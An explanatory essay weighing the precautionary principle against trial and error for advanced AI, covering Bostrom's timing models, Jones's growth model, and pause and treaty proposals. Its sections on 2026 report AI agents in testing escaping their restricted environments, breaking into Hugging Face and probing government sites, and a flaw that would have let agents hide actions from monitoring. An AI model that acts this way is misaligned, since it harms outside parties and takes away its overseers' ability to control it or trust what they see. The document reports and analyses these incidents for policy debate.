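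Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska developed the proactionary principle in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), which treats risk mainly as opportunity and makes the principle a foundation for transhumanism. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller argues for a "proactionary state" and expects politics to divide between "Up-Wingers", who oppose the dominance of precaution, and "Down-Wingers". He has suggested that such a state could redesign welfare to support people who take risks. This partly answers the complaint that innovators gamble with other people's safety, because a society that encourages experiments would also look after those the experiments harm, but it helps only if the losses are small enough to compensate.

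The "innovation principle" is similar to the proactionary principle but milder. In 2013 a group of chief executives and the European Risk Forum, a Brussels think tank with corporate members, proposed that officials considering precautionary laws should also take full account of the effect on innovation. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, objected that chemical and tobacco companies would benefit. Read literally, though, the proposal only adds innovation to the effects officials should weigh, much as Sunstein wanted. It includes no rule for cases where innovation and safety conflict.

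The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, has defended a bolder version. In a 2019 paper on AI, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued that governments should generally clear the way for innovations and add safeguards where necessary, because most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks. They are probably right about most innovations, but a policy that suits the typical case may be wrong for the exceptions, and officials applying it still need a way to recognize them.

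### Which errors can people learn from?

Trial and error works only if people can survive the errors, notice them in time, and undo or at least stop them. Early X-ray work roughly met these conditions. Operators suffered burns, and Clarence Dally, an assistant to Thomas Edison, died in 1904 from cancers caused by the radiation. The injuries appeared mainly on the hands of people known to have used the machines, so doctors could identify the cause and begin to use shielding. Max More lists X-rays among the inventions that precaution would have prevented, and he may be right, but operators were seriously harmed before people learned to make the work safer.

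Trial and error does more damage when the harm takes longer to appear. Suppose a product gains a million users a year and gives each one a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal disease. If the disease appears within a year, the first million users suffer about 1,000 deaths before anyone can react. If it appears after twenty years, 20 million people have used the product, and about 20,000 of them will die even if sales stop that day. Asbestos is a real example of delayed harm, because the cancers it causes take decades to develop.

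People also disagree about whose survival counts. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, discuss fossil fuel production. The companies gain from acting quickly and fixing problems as they arise, but they do not bear the whole burden of contamination. People who worry about their water would gain from waiting, because a mistake that a company can easily survive and learn from can be a disaster for a village.

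These conditions expose a gap in Wildavsky's theory. He recommended resilience when a danger is hard to predict, because trying to prevent unpredictable dangers wastes resources. But an unpredictable danger could also destroy the society that is supposed to learn from it, leaving nobody to recover. His concession that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm covers such a case, but his tests, which consider whether the danger is predictable and whether a safe remedy exists, do not identify it. Taleb and colleagues designed their principle for this situation.

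### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a survivable error can be hard to reverse. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people could easily change a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century royal commission on motor cars, which thought their worst problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The commission could not have planned for smog or suburbs, and by the time these arrived, millions of people depended on cars.

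The dilemma is a problem for both precaution and trial and error. Early precautions about cars may guard against dust but miss smog, while trial and error may reveal the smog only after people can no longer give up their cars. Some writers treat precaution as the way out because it allows action while change is still easy, but acting early on poor information can produce false positives.

Collingridge's own remedy was a careful form of trial and error, in which societies choose technologies they can correct, introduce them gradually, keep decisions decentralized, and make sure they learn quickly and cheaply. This is a more definite guide than a general preference for innovation or restriction, because officials can compare options by how easily people could abandon each one. The same test applies to restrictions as well as technologies. A temporary limit on a new product is usually easy to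 reverse, but a limit that forces an industry to close its factories and dismiss its engineers may not be.

### Resilience as a policy for AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied these ideas to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. They call a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They also reject multiplying an outcome's value by its probability, because estimates of AI risk have no good basis and vary by orders of magnitude.

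Their alternative is to prepare for surprises. They would fund early warning systems, require developers to be transparent, protect whistleblowers, and help hospitals and other defenders use AI to find weaknesses in their own software. They call these "no regret" measures because they would help however AI develops. The measures avoid Sunstein's objection more neatly than most rules do, because an official can adopt them without deciding which disaster is more likely.

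Their proposals to encourage competition and openly released models do not have this advantage. They think these policies would prevent a few companies from becoming single points of failure, but admit that the policies could make a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models, because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies. Openness may be the right policy, but it is among the hardest to reverse, so Collingridge's test counts against it.

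Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI models to a few licensed companies would create a brittle system in which one leak could undo the protection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add that open models are at most months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain little time. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but think it needs a stronger justification because it restricts people before any harm has occurred. They also concede that the American government has done little to build resilience. Without that work, resilience is a weaker alternative to restriction than it is in theory.

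Much of their confidence rests on the claim that organizations won't let an AI system make important decisions until it has behaved reliably in less critical settings, where a system that takes its goals too literally will fail. They also expected that agents (AI systems that act on their own) trained to maximize a single objective would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world situations. Events in 2026 tested both claims.

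### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the break-in to July 11–13 and reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19. OpenAI halted some of its training, then later restarted it. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company stopped training its latest models in late September. It announced this hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead connects the halt with a research model that had gained limited internet access that month. Training resumed on October 1.

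People who favor resilience can point out that the July error was survivable. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, said that the agents had stolen no critical data. Wolf also said that safety limits on closed models blocked the company's attempt to analyze the attack, so it switched to an open model. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration had required American companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. If so, a precaution against hackers hampered the victim of a break-in, which is the kind of countervailing risk Graham and Wiener described. Wolf added that the qualities that make open models useful to defenders can also help attackers.

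OpenAI also appears to have learned from the incident. Before restarting, it had teams of its own agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a data compression tool that many other companies use, and that the tool's maintainers then released a corrected version. This fits Wildavsky's view of trial and error, since an error in one place made people elsewhere safer. Keeping powerful models inside a few companies would not have prevented the incident, because it began inside such a company.

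Supporters of precaution can reply that the agents were in the kind of less critical setting that Narayanan and Kapoor had relied on to catch bad behavior. The test did reveal the fault, but it harmed an outside company in the process. The agents were also effective enough to be dangerous, contrary to the 2025 expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that this was a test with reduced safeguards, and that no one had given the agents any important decisions to make. But they had argued that testing would keep failures away from the public, and this test did not.

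The evidence on whether errors are noticed in time is less favorable to resilience. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI detected anything. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists two earlier incidents, from May and June, that came to light only after the July one, so outsiders could not have learned from them sooner. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* explains that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents. The complaint also says that in September OpenAI detected an escaping agent within minutes, but that the training run continued for two more hours. No court has tested these allegations.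 OpenAI told NPR, for *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified.

Both sides can cite the halts in support of their view. The halts were short, they responded to actual failures, and the company reversed them, which fits trial and error. Yet OpenAI also promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a precautionary rule would. Unlike in a strict precautionary regime, the developer also judged whether it had met that burden. On October 22 METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production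 safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Outside scrutiny has increased since then. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four independent evaluators access to unreleased models and monitoring systems, and that the evaluators will publish some of their findings. A supporter of precaution could also accept this resilience measure, which does not stop development. OpenAI released new models on November 17. Its chief scientist called days later for a limit on the most powerful systems, but Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt to releases.

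Surviving one break-in is weak evidence that the next will be survivable. The case for trial and error would be stronger with evidence that developers now detect such behavior sooner and stop it faster. If California's account is right, detection was better in the September run than in July, but the response was still slow. Detection may also become harder. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warns in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that researchers may learn less from reading a model's written reasoning as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down.

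## What risks would come from slowing or forgoing advanced AI?

OpenAI's halts in 2026 lasted days or weeks, so they delayed progress only slightly. Opponents of longer delays argue that holding back advanced AI for years would be dangerous. People would keep dying of diseases that AI might help cure, and the world would lose AI's help against other catastrophes. Less careful developers might overtake those who stopped, and a badly designed pause might end in a sudden jump in what AI can do. The evidence for these claims varies a lot, and not all of them concern catastrophes.

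### Diseases that AI might help cure

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a superintelligence that shares human goals to find cures for all diseases and treatments that reverse aging. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hopes to compress a century of scientific progress into a decade, according to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*

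These are forecasts, and the results so far are more modest. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Zuojun Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, tested a lung drug that AI helped discover. Among 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. Larger trials are needed to confirm the result.

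Neither achievement needed superintelligence, so a society that restricted only the most powerful systems could keep such benefits. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and take years to reach most patients. There is good evidence that AI can speed up some steps of medical research, but none yet that it can stop aging.

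### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a risky operation, whereas critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient will probably die within months. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. Waiting for a more skillful surgeon could improve the odds, but the patient might die first.

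His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today will live another 40 years on average, which is roughly a global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that constant risk people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

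(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 percent. The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, that no one finds another way to live much longer, and that the worst outcome is death. It leaves out futures in which people survive under permanent oppression.

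### Waiting for safety

A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, the probability of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people keep dying in the meantime, at 2.5 percent a year to match the 40-year life expectancy. The best moment to launch comes when one more year of safety work would no longer make up for a year of deaths. That happens when the risk has fallen to

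(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
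|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Most of these delays are short, but the launch risks in the last column are alarming. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under the model is when there is still a 19 percent chance that everyone will die. If safety work is nearly useless, the best time to launch comes at an even higher risk, because waiting does little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk, so nobody knows which row applies.

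People may also value extra years less as they accumulate. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. Bostrom represents this with a standard economic formula in which the value of *L* remaining years is proportional to *L*<sup>0.74</sup>, with the exponent taken from health economics research. In the simple model, this lowers the 97 percent cutoff only to about 93 percent. But an exponent of 0.1, which means that people care much less about later centuries, would lower it to 30 percent. The research concerns lives of ordinary length, so it is weak evidence about how people would value a thirteenth century of life.

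In the fuller version, Bostrom also discounts future years by 3 percent annually and counts life after a successful launch as twice as good as life now. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8.4 years, which leaves a risk of about 21 percent. These changes partly cancel out because discounting and diminishing value favor waiting, while a better life after launch favors speed.

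### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work. He therefore expects rapid safety progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

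In one scenario, AGI is five years away and launching it today would carry a 50 percent risk. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives, then at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best plan in the model is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives, by which point the risk has fallen to about 20 percent. If developers could also speed up the stage before AGI arrives, the best plan would be to skip the five-year wait entirely and still pause for 1.3 years.

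His summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly toward AGI and then slowing down before deploying it widely. He adds that, instead of fixing a launch date, developers should launch sooner if safety tests go well and later if they go badly. In the newsletter issue *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark of Anthropic notes that critics might compare this advice to catching a falling knife, because a pause that comes slightly too early or too late could fail.

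The plan also depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed. Bostrom's reasons for expecting one are plausible, since engineers learn more from a real machine than from a sketch. But an advanced system might behave well only while people are testing it, and it could escape during the tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

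### Consent, future people and the spread of risk

Häggström objects that the paper does not discuss consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a thousand-year life. The surgery comparison strengthens this objection, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission and a company launching superintelligence would in effect be operating on everyone.

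In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but someone else can still analyze the trade-offs to inform that decision. Similarly, he said, people can study the consequences of launching AI without settling who should decide. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it does not answer the demand for consent. A high life expectancy would not give anyone the right to launch without consent.

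The models also count only people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting approach. Someone who thinks it matters whether humanity continues will see extinction as far worse than eight billion early deaths. Critics in the online discussion added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account and wanted to work out its implications. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. His critics accepted that governments favor the living but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

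Even a moderate concern for the future lengthens the optimal delay in the model. When the extinction risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the delay could roughly double, from 9.4 to almost 20 years, if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make human survival more likely. The extinction risk at launch would then fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

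Another objection is that Bostrom's simple model ignores how the risk is spread. He notes that its probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model therefore treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people in exchange for very long lives for the rest. Nearly everyone would call that exchange an atrocity. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people in a lottery differently from letting technology advance.

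People also differ in what they stand to gain. An early launch suits those who are old, sick or poor, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favors launching sooner. Someone who thinks about seventy years make a full life would favor waiting, because a failed launch could deny the young those years. Bostrom doubts this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or older. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value extra years, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get them.

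### When future people count

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He began with an argument for speed. If humanity could eventually settle other star systems, every delay in doing so would prevent an enormous number of good lives. He estimated that about 100 trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay, even counting only biological people.

Yet Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who counts future people should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades would lose only a tiny part of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, and he estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

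In the 2026 model, by contrast, a one-year delay that cut the risk from 18 percent to about 16 percent would not be worthwhile. The papers are consistent because they assess delay for different groups of people. *Astronomical Waste* had already acknowledged that utilitarians who care only about existing people should accept a modified version of its conclusion. Anyone who cites the 97 percent figure as a reason for speed therefore needs to justify excluding future people.

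### Growth against existential risk

The economist Charles Jones studied wealth as well as health in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year. Society chooses when to stop using AI and keeps the living standard it has reached by then.

Suppose one more year of AI brings 10 percent more consumption and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The gamble is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, since 10 percent divided by 1 percent is ten. Jones puts the current American value at about six, which is low enough to justify the gamble. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to additional consumption, so they should eventually stop taking the gamble.

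In Jones's model, how soon a planner should stop running AI depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, the planner runs AI for 40 years. People end up about 55 times richer if they survive, but the chance of extinction along the way is about one in three. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, the planner stops after four or five years, having accepted an extinction risk of about 4 percent. In that case, even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above about one in seven, because well-being then has a ceiling.

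Longer lives would justify taking more risk, because extra years do not lose value the way extra goods do. Suppose AI halved a death rate of 1 percent a year and people discounted the future by 1 percent a year. The discounted value of an average life would rise by a third, which would justify an extinction risk of up to 25 percent. Jones also found that people should tolerate much greater risks if AI reduces mortality. So in both his model and Bostrom's, the case for accepting a large risk of extinction depends mainly on medical progress, for which the evidence is still limited.

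### Other catastrophes

Bostrom suggests that advanced AI could also help countries avoid war and defend against new biological weapons. If so, forgoing it would leave humanity exposed to extinction from causes other than AI. He cites a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", when it is rich enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten that period.

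The size of this danger is a matter of judgment. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that there was a 1 in 30 chance of an engineered pandemic causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and a 1 in 10 chance of AI doing so. If the pandemic risk is spread evenly over the century, a ten-year delay adds at most about a third of a percentage point, even if AI would have eliminated the pandemic risk. The delay would offset this increase by cutting the risk from AI from 10 percent to about 9.7 percent. Ord's numbers are rough and the calculation ignores lost cures, but it suggests that preventing other catastrophes is a weak reason to hurry.

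AI could also make the same catastrophes more likely. Bostrom warns that systems close to AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise tensions enough to start a war. A pause at that stage could prolong the danger by keeping those systems in use while delaying better defenses. This is a plausible worry about pausing at that stage, but it gives no reason to think that reaching it made the world safer.

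### Rivals and sudden jumps

If only careful developers slow down, less careful ones may reach dangerous capabilities first. Suppose a careful company's system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's would have a 20 percent chance. If the careful company stops and the rival doesn't, the danger doubles. Bostrom lists related possible side effects, including secret programs, accusations of cheating that lead to conflict, and exemptions that move AI work from civilian companies to the military. He doesn't estimate how likely they are.

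Countries have cheated on arms treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people. The program did not give it a decisive advantage over the countries that kept their promise. There is good evidence that rivals may continue dangerous work despite an agreement to stop, but weaker evidence that the result is worse than an open race would have been.

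The argument also assumes that the developer who stops is the safer one, and every company has reason to believe this of itself. The argument applies much more to a company or country acting alone than to a pause that all the leading developers observe. A leader can also slow down without losing its place by using part of its head start to work on safety. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up, though he notes that any lead is now only a few months.

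The sudden-jump argument, often called the overhang argument, is that if a pause stops large training runs while chips and software keep improving, developers could train a much more powerful system almost at once when the pause ends. People would then have no time to learn from the systems in between. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued through a five-year pause, developers would need only about 1/180 as much computing power for the same performance.

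A real pause would probably produce a smaller jump. Researchers find many improvements by running large experiments, which a pause would limit, and chip companies would invest less if their biggest customers stopped buying. Developers could also increase the size of their systems gradually after the pause. The mechanism is plausible, but no one has observed it in AI.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months had carried out dozens of tests, including the most powerful explosion people have ever set off. This shows that a country can use a pause to prepare, though the same three countries agreed to ban most kinds of tests in 1963.

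### Lost benefits and catastrophes

The risks of holding back AI differ in kind as well as in the evidence for them.

| Danger | Kind of harm | Does it remain if everyone stops for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from diseases AI might help cure | Lost benefit | Yes |
| Pandemics or wars AI might help prevent | Catastrophe | Yes |
| A less careful developer takes the lead | Catastrophe | No |
| A sudden jump after a pause | Catastrophe | No |

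The strong version of the precautionary principle counts all of these as harm. People die for lack of a cure just as they die in accidents, so this version forbids pausing advanced AI as well as building it. Bostrom's models also measure both lost cures and catastrophes in years of life, but they compare the totals, which yields a decision.

Principles limited to catastrophes separate catastrophic harms from lost benefits. Under the rule that Taleb and colleagues proposed, deaths from cancer or old age do not count as ruin, however numerous, because they don't spread through the whole system and end it. Steel's favored version is harder to apply because he counts severe harm to many millions of people as a catastrophe, and that many people could die during a long delay in curing major diseases. Someone using his version has to decide whether the delay causes a catastrophe or postpones a benefit.

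The dangers from rivalry and a sudden jump are catastrophic, but they are dangers of AI itself, developed in a worse way. They are reasons not to slow down carelessly or alone, and whether they rule out a particular pause depends on its design. Giving up AI permanently would risk ruin only through the pandemics and wars that AI might have prevented. A precautionary principle limited to catastrophes would prohibit both building AI and forgoing it if those dangers, and AI's ability to avert them, met the same standard of evidence as the danger from AI.

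## Does the paralysis objection defeat calls to pause or ban advanced AI?

Some people who want to hold back advanced AI would forbid the most powerful systems until someone shows that they are safe, which is the strong version of the precautionary principle applied to one technology. Others would let companies keep building, but more slowly and under outside supervision. The paralysis objection is a serious problem for a ban but has little force against supervised development. Its force against a ban also depends a good deal on how supporters argue for the ban.

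### What the campaigners want

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. The signatories want governments to ban any attempt to build superintelligence, and to keep the ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. The public would also have to be strongly in favor.

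This is strong precaution, because the ban is the default and cannot be lifted without evidence of safety. But it applies only to superintelligence, not to existing AI. The condition about public support goes beyond safety, since a system that every scientist trusted would still be illegal if most people did not want it. That condition addresses Häggström's complaint that nobody has asked for the public's consent.

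The signatories did not explain how a ban would work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to implement one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Under their treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using DeepSeek-R1 itself. The coalition would also restrict research that makes general AI models more capable.

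The halt might last decades. The treaty's proposers suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving AI alignment problems (making systems pursue the goals people intend) and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence.

This too is strong precaution for large training runs. But Scher and colleagues defend their treaty because they think racing ahead is even more dangerous, not because they think a plausible danger is enough to justify a ban. They admit that the treaty would give up useful AI, hurt industry, end the American lead and create monitoring powers that governments could abuse. Because they are comparing options, the objection that the strong version forbids every option doesn't apply to their argument. Congress made the same kind of comparison when it required licenses for new drugs.

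Dario Amodei's proposal is much milder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that a more capable version of the swarm that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
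- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had. Nobody would have to prove a model harmless before building it, as strong precaution would require, so pacing is closer to the weak version, with a response that grows with the evidence of danger.

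In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the idea into five principles for legislation. Four cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and the general pace of development. The other, which comes nearest to a prohibition, is a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without people in control of the process.

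### Who is against slowing down

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. A worldwide halt would need the agreement of both governments, and both had dismissed a much weaker proposal.

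By the autumn of 2026, the American government accepted some supervision of AI but refused to slow AI development. It had agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and its White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

Trump's reason is that a country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't, which is a claim about countervailing risk. Amodei shares part of this worry. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that pacing must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports limits on selling China advanced chips. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely.

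The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the worry about authoritarian states applies only if China keeps going while others stop. He wanted Amodei to say whether a universal pause would be desirable, and he found no argument in Amodei's essay for the belief that AI can be built safely. The criticism is fair because someone who opposes even a universal pause has to rely on the other two reasons.

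Some critics doubt the companies more than the principle. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they develop. Withholding releases would do little about accidents that happen before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

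### Does the law already require precaution?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They consider precaution a general principle of international law that now applies beyond the environment. In 2011, for example, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring seabed mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the science is insufficient. The paper combines this principle with the right to life in human rights treaties, which would let people bring cases in court.

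The duty is less settled than that suggests. A World Trade Organization panel said in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof, at least under the river treaty it was interpreting. Druzin and colleagues report both rulings and concede that a reversed burden still lacks enough international support.

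They favor one for AI anyway, because developers are best placed to understand their own products. They think governments should keep an AI product off the market until people fully understand its potential adverse effects, including any threat to human existence. That is a very demanding form of the strong version of the precautionary principle, whereas the duty to regulate rests mainly on the wording of the Rio Declaration, which states a weak version, so someone can accept the duty and reject the market rule. The rule also applies too late for the danger they have in mind, since an AI system can escape during testing.

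Opponents of precaution for AI often borrow from Sunstein. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who cites *Laws of Fear* and contrasts the certain benefits of AI with existential risks on which there is no consensus. McGinnis would postpone regulation aimed at those risks until regulators know more. Castro and McLaughlin, who defend the innovation principle, similarly blame unnecessary barriers on exaggerated fears. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said a California safety bill would make developers engage in "speculative fiction". The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

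Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein's own catastrophe principle supports regulating extreme AI risks. They are right, and this undercuts anyone who cites him against all such regulation. But the principle also requires weighing a precaution's costs and the dangers it creates, so it doesn't show that a ban is better than supervision.

McGinnis contrasts AI's certain benefits with its speculative dangers, but the certain benefits come from AI that the proposed bans would mostly leave alone. The benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as its dangers. His argument is therefore good against restrictions on ordinary AI but much weaker against restrictions on the most powerful kind.

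### The evidence dilemma

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" for regulators in the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which they wrote for about 30 governments and international organizations. Measures that officials adopt on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if officials wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make protection impossible.

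The dilemma is not a paralysis argument. Both choices may turn out to be mistakes, but nothing forbids either of them, so an official can ask which mistake would be worse and how likely it is. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for acting on unreliable evidence, provides a way to do the calculation. A regulator should restrict a technology if the evidence is more than *T* times as likely to appear when the technology is dangerous as when it is safe, where

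*T* = (chance it is safe ÷ chance it is dangerous) × (cost of a needless restriction ÷ cost of a missed danger)

The cost of a missed danger is the extra loss from failing to restrict something dangerous. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, a needless restriction costs $1 trillion, and a missed danger costs $100 trillion. Then *T* = 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and the regulator should restrict the technology unless the evidence favors safety by more than 11 to 1.

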